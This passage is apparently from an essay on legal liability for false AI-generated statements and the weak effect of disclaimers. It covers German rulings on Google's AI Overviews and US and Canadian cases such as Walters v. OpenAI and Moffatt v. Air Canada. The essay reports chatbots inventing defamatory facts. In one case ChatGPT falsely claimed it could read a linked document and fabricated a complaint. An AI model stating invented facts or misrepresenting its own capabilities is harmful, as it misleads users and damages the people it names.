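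Orange highlighting reduced trust by about a third of a point in Li and Aral's experiment, and answers that few other users had supposedly found helpful scored 0.21 points lower than answers that most had. Both cues gave readers a reason to doubt a particular answer or topic. Readers' trust was therefore not already as low as it could go, and it fell when they had such a specific reason.

Trusting AI answers less in general would not protect people anyway, because they can think AI is unreliable and still not know which of its answers to reject. The database students distrusted chatbots, but they still consulted one, changed right answers to wrong ones and ended up more confident.

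The evidence therefore favors the view that generic warnings do little. But in both experiments that measured decisions, a disclaimer that was placed inside the advice and told people to check may have helped them resist some errors. Google's fine print now also tells people to double-check, but it comes after the answer, and no experiment described here followed people long enough to measure the effect of hundreds of exposures.

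Li and Aral write that only search companies can test such designs on live search pages, and that the companies are unlikely to publish the results. Agarwal and Sen's field experiment suggests this is too pessimistic. A similar experiment could remove only the disclaimer for some users, then compare how often people with and without it open the sources when the Overview is wrong.

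## The Munich and Berlin rulings on Google's AI Overviews

German courts have had to decide whether a search company can defend a false statement by arguing that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. The claimants were businesses and individuals who said the answers had harmed them, such as publishers wrongly linked to fraud, rather than readers who had been misled. The rulings all come from regional courts, which hear larger civil disputes at first instance and do not bind one another. Each concerned a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from doing something before a full trial.

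### An Overview that began with "Yes"

A Munich publishing house with twelve imprints sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. One of its companies publishes on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggests that word to people who type the name.

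The AI Overview began with "Ja" (yes) and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It said the shop lured people into subscriptions they did not know they were buying, demanded money from customers who had already paid, and kept changing its name. It also linked the shop to other companies and, under the heading "What you can do", advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to consult a lawyer. A second search six days later produced a different text. This one also began with "Ja" and claimed that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls many of them could not remember.

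Both Overviews cited a law firm's article warning about another business. Munich Regional Court I (2026) noted that the article does not mention the publishers and that no linked page connected them with the other companies. Google's software had apparently merged several businesses into one.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A similar Overview still appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. At some point before the judgment, the text changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

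In court, Google argued that the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies. It also produced customer reviews and forum posts about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and name changes. This did not persuade the court. Under German law, whoever makes a damaging factual claim has to prove it, and reviews by unknown users did not do so. The users also complained about poor service, not about being subscribed unknowingly.

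On 28 May 2026 the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a debt collection company. This claim is not damaging in itself, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they had not. The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs. The case did not concern damages.

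### Direct and indirect liability

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets people demand that others stop interfering with their rights. Courts apply it to reputation, including a company's. The person who has to stop is called a *Störer*, roughly an "interferer". Fault is irrelevant, so the publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless.

A direct interferer causes harm by its own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false story. An indirect interferer knowingly contributes to what another person has done, for example by linking to that person's website. To tell them apart in search cases, German courts ask whether the company merely helps people find other people's content or has adopted that content as its own. They judge this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user, who considers the whole page, and they are supposed to be cautious about finding that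 a company has adopted the content.

The distinction determines how much a search company has to do. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated a search engine as at most an indirect interferer for its ordinary results. The court reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines, and that no search company can check every page or question every author. A search company therefore has to act only after someone specifically notifies it of a violation that is obvious at first glance. In 2013 the same court had held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, because Google's program produces the word combinations, but required it to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

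Google wanted the 2018 rule to apply to AI Overviews. It had a good chance of winning under that rule, because nobody can tell at a glance whether two publishers have dealings with a third company.

### Why the Munich court attributed the text to Google

The court held Google liable as a direct interferer. In its view, an Overview is an answer that Google's AI writes in its own words and arranges in its own order, rather than a list of results. The word "Ja" already went further than any link could, because it confirmed the suspicion in the search. Nothing on the linked pages corresponded to the section on typical features of the scam or the advice on what to do. Because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, Google had to accept responsibility for what the AI produced.

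The court gave most weight to the invented connection. The law firm's article was not about the publishers, so it would hardly have appeared as the leading source on them if Google had shown only search results.

The court then found that the reasons for the 2018 rule did not apply to AI Overviews. Google cannot investigate every website, but it can compare its own summary with the source pages without contacting their authors. People can manage the amount of information online by using ordinary links, so Overviews are convenient but not essential. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

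The court's best argument is that people in the publishers' position would otherwise have no effective remedy against anyone. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because it had never written about them. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, it could also leave a false statement online whenever the falsehood took some work to establish. This gap exists only because the AI added a claim that was not in its sources. When an Overview accurately repeats a false page, the victim can still pursue whoever wrote the page.

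Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) said the judgment could make Google liable "every time the summaries invent false claims". But the court thought Google might have to check an Overview only after someone had complained about it. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The court did reject the further condition that the violation be obvious. A later court could follow this ruling and still excuse Google until it receives a complaint.

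The court classed the phrase "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, and the German constitution protects even harsh and unfounded opinions. But the court gave this one little protection, partly because it rested on false facts and partly because an algorithm had produced it, so it did not express anyone's conviction. The court thus treated Google as a speaker when holding it liable but did not give it a speaker's full freedom of expression. These positions are compatible if a company can be responsible for what its product does without holding any belief that the product expresses, as a manufacturer is responsible for a fryer that tips over. In that case, however, the court relied less on Google having "said" something than its language suggests.

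### The argument that users know better

Google's defence resembled the argument for a generic disclaimer. Google argued that reasonable users see the links, understand that the summary is based on other people's pages, and so recognise that Google takes no responsibility for the content. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can check the summary against the links and usually know that they must, because AI-generated information "should not be blindly trusted".

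The court answers this in paragraph 43 of its judgment (LG München I, 2026). It repeats that the summary went beyond the linked pages, so users would have been wrong to treat it as other people's content. It accepts that Google may be right about what users know and can do, but holds that someone who makes a statement is not normally excused just because others could disprove it with further research.

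To support this, the court drew on press law. German courts have long recognised "front-page readers", people who see a magazine cover in passing and never open the magazine. If the cover makes a claim that can be understood on its own, the publisher is liable for it even if the article inside corrects it. Courts have applied the same rule to teasers on websites and in apps. An AI Overview can also be understood on its own, so Google is in the same position as a publisher that prints a false headline.

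The comparison fits what is known about readers, who rarely open the links in a summary. It also favors Google in one respect, because a person who opens the magazine finds the correct story, while a person who opened every link under the Verlagshaus24 Overview would have found pages that did not mention the supposed connection and would have had to infer from its absence that the Overview was wrong.

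The court also pointed out that Google praised the feature as useful while arguing that nobody should rely on it. If people generally regarded Overviews as unreliable and had to check every link themselves, much of the benefit Google claimed would disappear. Google could reply that people need to check only when something important depends on the answer. But a shopper who sees a warning about an unfamiliar shop has little reason to research it, since they lose nothing by going elsewhere, even though the shop loses a sale.

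This shows a limit of disclaimers that the court did not spell out. The usual argument, that a person who has read the warning and carries on accepts the risk, covers only risks to that person. A reader cannot accept a risk on behalf of a publisher who is not party to the search. A disclaimer helps such a third party only if it stops readers from believing the false statement.

### What the court left undecided about warnings

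The court found that nothing in the Overview indicated that its content might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. The judgment describes the heading "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI) and a three-dot menu that opened a box with information about the source, but the court did not treat either as a warning. It therefore did not have to decide whether a prominent warning beside the answer would have changed the outcome.

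Some of its reasoning would apply even with a warning. The chance to disprove a statement would still not excuse it, and the argument about usefulness would be stronger, because Google itself would be telling people not to rely on the feature. Showing that it had been careful would not help Google against an injunction, which does not require fault, but might help against a claim for damages, for which German law generally does require fault.

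The comparison with front pages could turn out differently, because it depends on what a reader takes from the part that is visible at once. A warning that appears only after the reader presses "Show more" is like the article inside the magazine, and would probably be just as ineffective as a defence. A warning directly above the answer would be part of the cover, so Google could argue that the reader had seen a tentative statement rather than a firm one.

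But the disclaimer "AI responses may include mistakes" does not correct the sentence "Yes, Verlagshaus24 is known for dubious business practices". The later Overview did correct it, by telling readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, but this did not prevent the injunction. German courts normally presume that someone who has infringed a right will do so again unless they sign a binding promise not to, with a penalty for breaking it. Google had not signed one, and said it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old statements again.

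### Imitation perfumes in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, Berlin Regional Court II took a very different view of the same feature (LG Berlin II, 2026). The applicant belongs to a perfume and cosmetics group. When users asked Google for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins) of one of the applicant's perfumes, an AI answer listed companies that sell cheap imitations and linked to their websites. These answers appeared in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a separate part of Google Search where users can ask the AI questions and follow-up questions. For some searches, Google also showed advertisements for imitations above the Overview.

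The perfume company argued that Google was infringing its trademarks. It said the public sees the answers as Google's own statements because they appear prominently on the search page and Google doesn't distance itself from them or mark them as someone else's. It added that Google trains the AI, decides which pages to index, formats the answers and places them above the other results.

The court rejected the application. Under EU law, a trademark owner can act only against someone who "uses" the mark, and the EU's Court of Justice has set two conditions for what counts as use. The company must control the use, because otherwise it could not obey an order to stop. It must also use the mark in its own commercial communication, meaning to promote its own business, goods or services. Creating the technical conditions for others to use a mark is not enough, even if the company is paid for it.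 On this basis, the Court of Justice decided in 2010 that Google does not itself use trademarks when it lets advertisers select them as keywords. In 2022 it decided that an online marketplace can be using a mark if shoppers might think that the marketplace itself sells the goods.

The Berlin judges found that Google met neither condition. On control, they held that Google does not steer an answer's content, which depends on what information published by others fits the user's question. The perfume company had shown no sign that Google favoured its advertisers. On communication, the judges thought it far-fetched that a reasonable user would connect Google's search service with the perfumes in an answer.

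The judges rejected the argument that Google had displayed the answer prominently without distancing itself from it. In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands that Google has only created a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write anything of its own. They concluded that Google had nothing to distance itself from, even if the answer did not expressly refer to its sources. They also thought the placement supported their view, because users can tell from the Overview's position in front of the search results that it summarises them.

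The company's second claim, for unfair competition, failed because a perfume maker and a search engine are not competitors. Google receives nothing for mentioning the imitators in its answers, so any extra sales were at most a side effect. The judges treated the advertisements as separate from the AI text.

### How far the legal claims explain the results

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the type of legal claim. A reputation claim depends on whether Google made a false and damaging statement, while a trademark claim depends on whether it used a brand name to promote its own business. Google can be the author of a sentence about perfume without selling perfume, so the perfume company would probably have lost in Munich too.

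The facts differed as well. The pages that Google summarised in Berlin did compare the brands with imitations, whereas the Munich Overview contained a connection that no page made. The publishers had complained twice before going to court. The perfume company had also sent Google a warning letter, but it expressly told the judges that its case did not depend on whether Google had failed to act after learning of a violation.

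Even so, the judgments contradict each other on two points unrelated to the type of claim. The Berlin judges thought users see an Overview as a summary of other people's content, for which Google takes no responsibility, while the Munich judges thought it was Google's own statement. The Berlin judges also thought Google did not determine the content, whereas the Munich judges thought only Google could influence the algorithms that did.

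The Munich court is more convincing about control, at least where the AI adds something. The Berlin judges wrote that the result depends exclusively on what other people have published. That cannot be true when an Overview associates a publisher with companies that none of the source pages connect it to. The audit by Xu and colleagues suggests that such additions are fairly common. If the Berlin judges had heard the Verlagshaus24 case, they would have had to qualify their statement or explain how Google's sources were responsible for something they did not contain.

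The disagreement about users is harder to resolve. Both courts described a reasonable user, and neither judgment cites a study of real ones. Both assumptions may well hold in practice, since people may know that the AI has summarised web pages and still believe what it tells them. For the Berlin judges it was enough that users know where the summary comes from, because a trademark claim depends on whether people connect Google with the goods. The Munich judges were concerned with whether users believe the summary, because that belief damages a reputation.

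*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, treats the Munich and Berlin judgments as two sides of an emerging debate. According to SKW Schwarz, another German firm, if courts regard an AI answer as the provider's own statement, the provider is liable in principle as if it had written the text. It can then rely on the exemptions for search engines and hosting services only to a limited extent, if at all.

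Neither outcome depended on a disclaimer. Google won in Berlin without one, because the judges thought users needed no reminder that the content came from elsewhere. The Munich court held Google liable even assuming that users already knew the information a disclaimer would have contained.

### Frankfurt and the rest of the answer

An earlier case shows what kind of wording can protect a search company. In July 2025 a group of plastic surgeons asked Frankfurt Regional Court to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the Overview described surgeons severing the part of the penis hidden inside the body and moving it outside, when they actually cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. The surgeons feared the description would frighten patients away, and accused Google of abusing its dominant position in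 the search market.

The court dismissed the application on 10 September 2025. It found the Overview "ultimately not false", because the bullet points that followed explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments. A reader of the whole text would understand the operation correctly.

The Frankfurt and Munich rulings conflict less than they may seem to. The Frankfurt judges expected people to read to the end of the answer, while the Munich judges did not expect them to go on to other websites. A correction can therefore count in Google's favour if it is inside the answer, but not if it is elsewhere. It is unclear how a court would treat a correction hidden behind "Show more". The Frankfurt correction also worked because it addressed the specific point that was misleading. A general sentence about mistakes would have left readers with the same wrong idea of the operation.

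Google told the court that it labels the feature "Overview with AI" and that a menu explains how the text is produced. The judges did not expressly rule on whether this was enough. PPC Land infers from the decision that labels cannot excuse a demonstrably false statement. That is plausible but goes further than the court did. The court refused to treat the Overview as mere third-party information and doubted Google's claim that it had no influence over the output. It also thought it "entirely possible" that a false Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, and wanted particularly strict standards for health information. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* concluded that companies could now use competition law against false AI texts.

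### Hamburg and the claim to be factual

Two weeks later Hamburg Regional Court ruled on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. Grok answers questions publicly from its own account on X. On 6 August 2025 it replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that denies receiving any. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact then obtained an injunction against xAI.

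LG Hamburg (2025) held in a short order that users of X still read a post as a statement of fact when AI wrote it. The court reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. It also held that xAI had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its account. The order is a weak precedent on these questions because xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim about Campact was true.

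The Hamburg court nevertheless treated a system's description of itself as part of what it communicates. When a company advertises its AI as accurate, the AI's statements become more credible, and so more harmful when they are false. By the same logic, a warning could make them less credible, but a court would have to weigh it against everything else the company tells the public. Google warns that its answers may include mistakes, but it also says it shows Overviews only where it has high confidence in their quality.

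### Aachen, and the appeal in Munich

In autumn 2026 Google lost another case, this time over AI Mode. A doctor had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital until June. In August a colleague noticed that searching for his name with the German word for suspension from duties produced an answer about a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. That same day the doctor asked Google to delete the text, but Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either, and similar answers appeared for other search terms.

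Aachen Regional Court then prohibited the false answers, as *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reported in October. Pfitzer, a lawyer, opens by asking whether it is enough for a search company to point out that its technology is prone to error. In this case, doing so did not prevent an injunction. As in Munich, Google had received a precise complaint and left the statement online. A company that does this can hardly rely on a general warning about errors, because it knows of a particular one.

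Google publicly disputed the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), and had announced an appeal by 12 June. A preliminary injunction takes effect at once, and Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, still listed this one as in force in July. It is unclear whether the appeal court has since ruled. Its decision would be final in the injunction proceedings, because section 542 of Germany's code of civil procedure does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich and Berlin courts disagree about whose statement an Overview is, and the Federal Court of Justice could settle the question only if someone takes a case through a full trial.

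## Defamation and negligence cases in the United States and Canada

American defamation law requires a claimant to prove more than the German law behind the Munich injunction does. The Munich publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless or that they had lost money. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that a false statement of fact reached someone else, that whoever made it was at fault, and that it did harm, although courts sometimes presume the harm. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A disclaimer can help an AI company because it may stop readers from taking the text as fact and may count as evidence that the company took care.

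### ChatGPT and the invented embezzlement

The decision most favorable to disclaimers is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a trial judge in Georgia issued in May 2025. Mark Walters hosts radio programs about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had its press release and the complaint.

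OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then started a new conversation and gave only the document's web address. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the address again, it apologized and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. He asked again whether it could read the document, and it said yes and named the treasurer as Walters, who had never held the post. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), it also produced the full text of a complaint that did not exist.

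Riehl had several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. He had accepted terms of use stating that its output might not reflect "real people, places, or facts", and a line below the text box repeated the point throughout the conversation. A later reply in the exchange gave September 2021 as the end of ChatGPT's knowledge. He had used it for months and had seen it give "flat-out fictional" replies. He searched for news of the case, found nothing, and called the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. According to the ABA Journal, it took Riehl about an hour and a half to establish that the claims were false. He never printed them, but the legal element of publication did not require it. As Walters noted in an earlier brief, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Georgia law treats a libel as published once it reaches anyone other than its victim.

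The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed in the meantime. OpenAI stressed his testimony that he knew right away something was off. Walters quoted other passages, in which Riehl called the text "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he had not believed ChatGPT when it said it had no internet access, because its later replies convinced him otherwise. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that he had at one point suspected that ChatGPT was describing some other lawsuit from nonpublic files, but argued that no reasonable user could have read the text that way.

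On either account, Riehl checked the answer, as the warnings advised. But few readers will be as well placed to spot an error. He had known Walters for more than a decade, helped to run the foundation and had the real complaint in front of him, yet he testified that he suspected his friend for a time.

### What the warnings contributed to OpenAI's win

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one result. She did so on several separate grounds, and the warnings mattered differently to each.

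| Ground | Part played by the warnings | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable reader would not have taken the text as fact | Central | ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and had no recent information; he knew it invented things and did not believe the output |
| OpenAI was not negligent | Half of the evidence of reasonable care | OpenAI had worked to reduce errors; Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done |
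| OpenAI did not act with actual malice | Supporting | Nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing that this output was probably false |
| Walters could not recover damages | None | He conceded that he had suffered no loss, and he had not asked for a retraction |

OpenAI would probably have won without any disclaimers, because Walters had no evidence of fault and claimed no actual loss. But according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge wrote that the first ground was sufficient "alone", so a company can cite the decision as authority that warnings defeat a claim.

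Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that, for that first ground, the judge relied on not only a generic disclaimer but also ChatGPT's statements to Riehl that it lacked internet access and had a knowledge cutoff. Those warnings were about his specific request, so they gave him a reason to doubt this summary, which the standing disclaimer under the text box could not do.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product that it knew would invent facts. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. Her answer is convincing against such a broad argument, but a narrower one might have been harder to dismiss. ChatGPT had correctly refused Riehl's request at first, then answered when he entered the same address again. An expert could have testified on whether a careful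 developer would have prevented that, but Walters did not call one to rebut OpenAI's expert.

Walters had also argued that the disclaimers counted against OpenAI. If it constantly told users that ChatGPT might be wrong, he said, it knew that it was spreading falsehoods, like a neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". Cason held that actual malice requires awareness that the particular statement is probably false, and that knowing the system sometimes errs is not enough. This follows from the legal test, but it leaves an imbalance, because a general admission of error was too vague to prove what OpenAI knew about the sentence on Walters, while similar warnings helped to establish how a reader should have taken it.

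OpenAI cited precedents that gave weight to cautious language, but in most of them the cautious words, such as "could" or "we believe", were part of the disputed statement. Walters replied that the speakers in those cases had offered opinions or predictions, whereas ChatGPT had stated the embezzlement as fact and OpenAI had added only a general notice. He also relied on *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 Georgia case, for the rule that labeling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing a real person's conduct. This is a good reply to the general disclaimer, but it does not overcome ChatGPT's specific warnings to Riehl.

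The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the claim so weak that the opinion offers only limited guidance. He added that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if such disclaimers are enough to prevent liability. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the result, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check AI output. The negligence ruling does encourage companies to do both, because Cason counted both as taking care. The ruling on meaning gives them much less reason to reduce errors, since a company that could win every case by warning its readers would gain nothing in court from making its product more accurate.

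The decision does not bind other courts, and its assumption that users do not take AI text as fact may become outdated. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that this assumption will be harder to make as people come to rely on AI text in everyday and professional decisions.

### Google's disclaimer in the Starbuck case

Google relied on *Walters* when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued it in Delaware. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) accused Google of spreading "radioactive lies" about him through its AI products for nearly two years. The court's opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault, a nonexistent criminal record and a claim that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Google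 did not contend that any of them were true. Claims Journal (2026) describes his claims as being about Bard, Google's first chatbot, but Google had merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, about 18 months before the first of the 22 statements.

Starbuck had complained well before he sued. In December 2023 and February 2024, he posted on X about earlier false statements, tagging Google and some of its executives, and a Google employee corresponded with him about the problem. Google's legal department received his letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 before the first of the 22 statements appeared.

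Google moved to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck should lose even if everything he alleged was true. It contended that he had not described any damage that Tennessee law would recognize, had not shown that the statements reached anyone else, and had not alleged facts that amounted to actual malice. Google used its disclaimers to support the second and third arguments, saying that no reasonable person could rely on its AI's output after seeing the warnings and that the warnings were also evidence against malice.

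Judge Meghan Adams denied the motion on 24 July 2026. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and Google had not filed a copy. Google asked the judge to take judicial notice of the wording, which means accepting it as fact without the usual proof. She declined because she could not tell how prominent the disclaimer was, what it said at the time, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it.

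These questions would be difficult for Google if the disputed answer were an AI Overview whose warning appeared only after the reader clicked "Show more". To prove that a reader saw the warning, Google would have to show that the reader expanded the answer. It would also have to show which wording and layout it was using that day, since it has changed both several times.

Adams refused to hold, without evidence, that no reasonable person could have believed these statements, but she did not hold that reasonable people believe chatbots. Under Delaware law, Starbuck does not have to prove that anyone actually believed the statements, so Google could not rely on the part of *Walters* that was based on Riehl's disbelief. In any case, two people had allegedly approached Starbuck about statements Google's AI had given them. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed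 Starbuck had joined the riot.

She distinguished *Walters* on malice too. OpenAI won that case after discovery, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company knew of the error. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the problem and that Google did nothing. If he is right, a general warning would help Google as little as it did in Aachen. But the judge had not seen Starbuck's letters and could only assume that they might have identified the same falsehoods.

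Her ruling applied Delaware's low standard, under which a complaint survives if success is possible. Federal courts require success to be plausible. For the time being, she even accepted two "admissions" by Google's AI, that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that it had an engineered bias against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he otherwise accused of constant falsehood. The objection is strong because language models readily generate false figures and false explanations of their own behavior, so both allegations could fail once Google has to produce its records.

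To win at trial, Starbuck will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice. The question of whether AI text can be defamatory also remains open in Delaware, because Google conceded the point only for this motion. There appears to have been no later ruling on Google's disclaimers as of early December 2026.

### American claims over AI Overviews

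Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI Overview. It opened the case in March 2025 with a complaint and a summons (Wolf River Electric, *Summons*, 2025). According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the contractor's sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued it.

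If Wolf River can prove this, it will have most of what Walters lacked, namely customers who took the answer as fact and acted on it, and lost business as a result. It may also face a lower standard of fault, because a company the court does not consider a public figure usually needs to prove only negligence. Google can still argue that it took reasonable care, and *Walters* suggests that Google's warnings and its work on accuracy would both count in its favor.

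Much of the litigation since then has been about which court should hear the case. Google moved it from state to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that it had done so too late, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. Wolf River had served its complaint with a letter in which it put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million. The ruling concerned only the deadline, and as of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the Overview was defamatory or whether a warning affects the claim.

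A federal case in Illinois has gone further. James Keene, whose work as an FBI operative inspired the television series "Black Bird", alleges that Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence, and that one version said it was for murdering three women. One Overview cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says the article did not mention one. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene alleged that similar statements kept appearing until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were false.

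These are allegations, and Google had not responded to the new complaint as of mid-October. They resemble what happened in Munich and Aachen, where Google also received complaints and the false text reappeared or stayed up. A complaint can trigger a duty to act in Germany, but in the United States it is mainly evidence of what the company knew, so it could matter most to a public figure who has to prove actual malice.

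### A chatbot user and a search user

Judge Cason asked how a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would have understood the text. A disclaimer is weaker for search results because a search user is in a different position. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot, registered for it and accepted its terms. A warning stayed on screen while he wrote his questions, and he could challenge the answers, which he did. Someone who types a contractor's name into Google may only want its phone number. Google displays the Overview without being asked for it, and the searcher has had no earlier exchange in which the software produced contradictory answers or a message that it could not read something.

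Google can reply that its answer comes with links, whereas ChatGPT could not open the page Riehl wanted it to summarize. A careful searcher can look at the sources within seconds. But a court that counts the links as a safeguard should also consider Li and Aral's finding that even invalid links raise trust.

The searcher's incentives also differ. Riehl was a journalist with a possible story about a friend, and had good reason to find out whether it was true. A homeowner choosing a solar company can hire a different one instead, just as a shopper who reads about Verlagshaus24 can buy elsewhere. Careful people may do this even if they think the accusation is probably false, so the company may lose the contract even when a disclaimer makes them less certain.

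### Why a reader cannot consent for the person defamed

Consent is a defense to defamation in American law, but it must come from the person the statement concerns. For example, someone who asks a former employer to send a candid reference to a new one may have consented to what the reference contains. Riehl could accept OpenAI's terms for himself, but he could not waive a claim that belonged to Walters, who had no part in the conversation and received no warning of it. He also could not accept the risk of an error on Walters's behalf, just as a shopper could not accept that risk for the Munich publishers.

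A warning can still reduce the harm without the victim's permission if it leads readers to ignore the accusation. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people see a false accusation and the warning leads 200 of them to ignore it, the other 800 still think worse of the victim, however clearly the company warned them.

Courts usually ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, not how many people believed the statement. A judge may decide that a reasonable reader would have heeded the warning even if most real readers did not, and the victim then bears the loss that results when real readers believe the accusation. Experiments on disclaimers are therefore relevant evidence. If people who see a warning believe an accusation as readily as people who do not, it is hard to argue that the warning changed what the accusation meant.

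### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, provides a defense that does not depend on warnings. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has long protected search engines that link to false pages or show extracts from them. But the law also counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it, and that may well include a company whose model composes a sentence.

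Google's position would be stronger where an Overview closely repeats a false web page, and much weaker where the model adds an accusation that none of the pages contains. Such additions were also the Munich court's main reason for treating the text as Google's own. The question is unsettled, and neither leading case has tested it. OpenAI did not use the immunity as a ground for summary judgment in *Walters*, and Google did not use it to argue for dismissal in *Starbuck*.

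### The customer who relied on Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the person who read the false answer was also the one who lost money. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the refund, but Air Canada turned him down.

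He brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation against Air Canada at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, mostly online. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it made a misleading statement, that it did so carelessly, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that he lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the idea "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

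The airline also pointed out that the linked page gave the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

Google made the same argument in Munich, that the reader could have clicked, and it failed there too. But Air Canada was in a worse position than Google. It had written the policy that its chatbot misdescribed, it was selling Moffatt a ticket, and it could have limited the chatbot to repeating the policy page. Google's Overviews mostly concern facts that other people control, and its users pay nothing for an answer. A court could accept Rivers's reasoning and still find that Google owes searchers no similar duty. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind courts.

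American law gives Google some support on that point. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, while Google's own system writes an Overview. A person harmed by a wrong health answer would have to persuade a court that this difference creates a duty.

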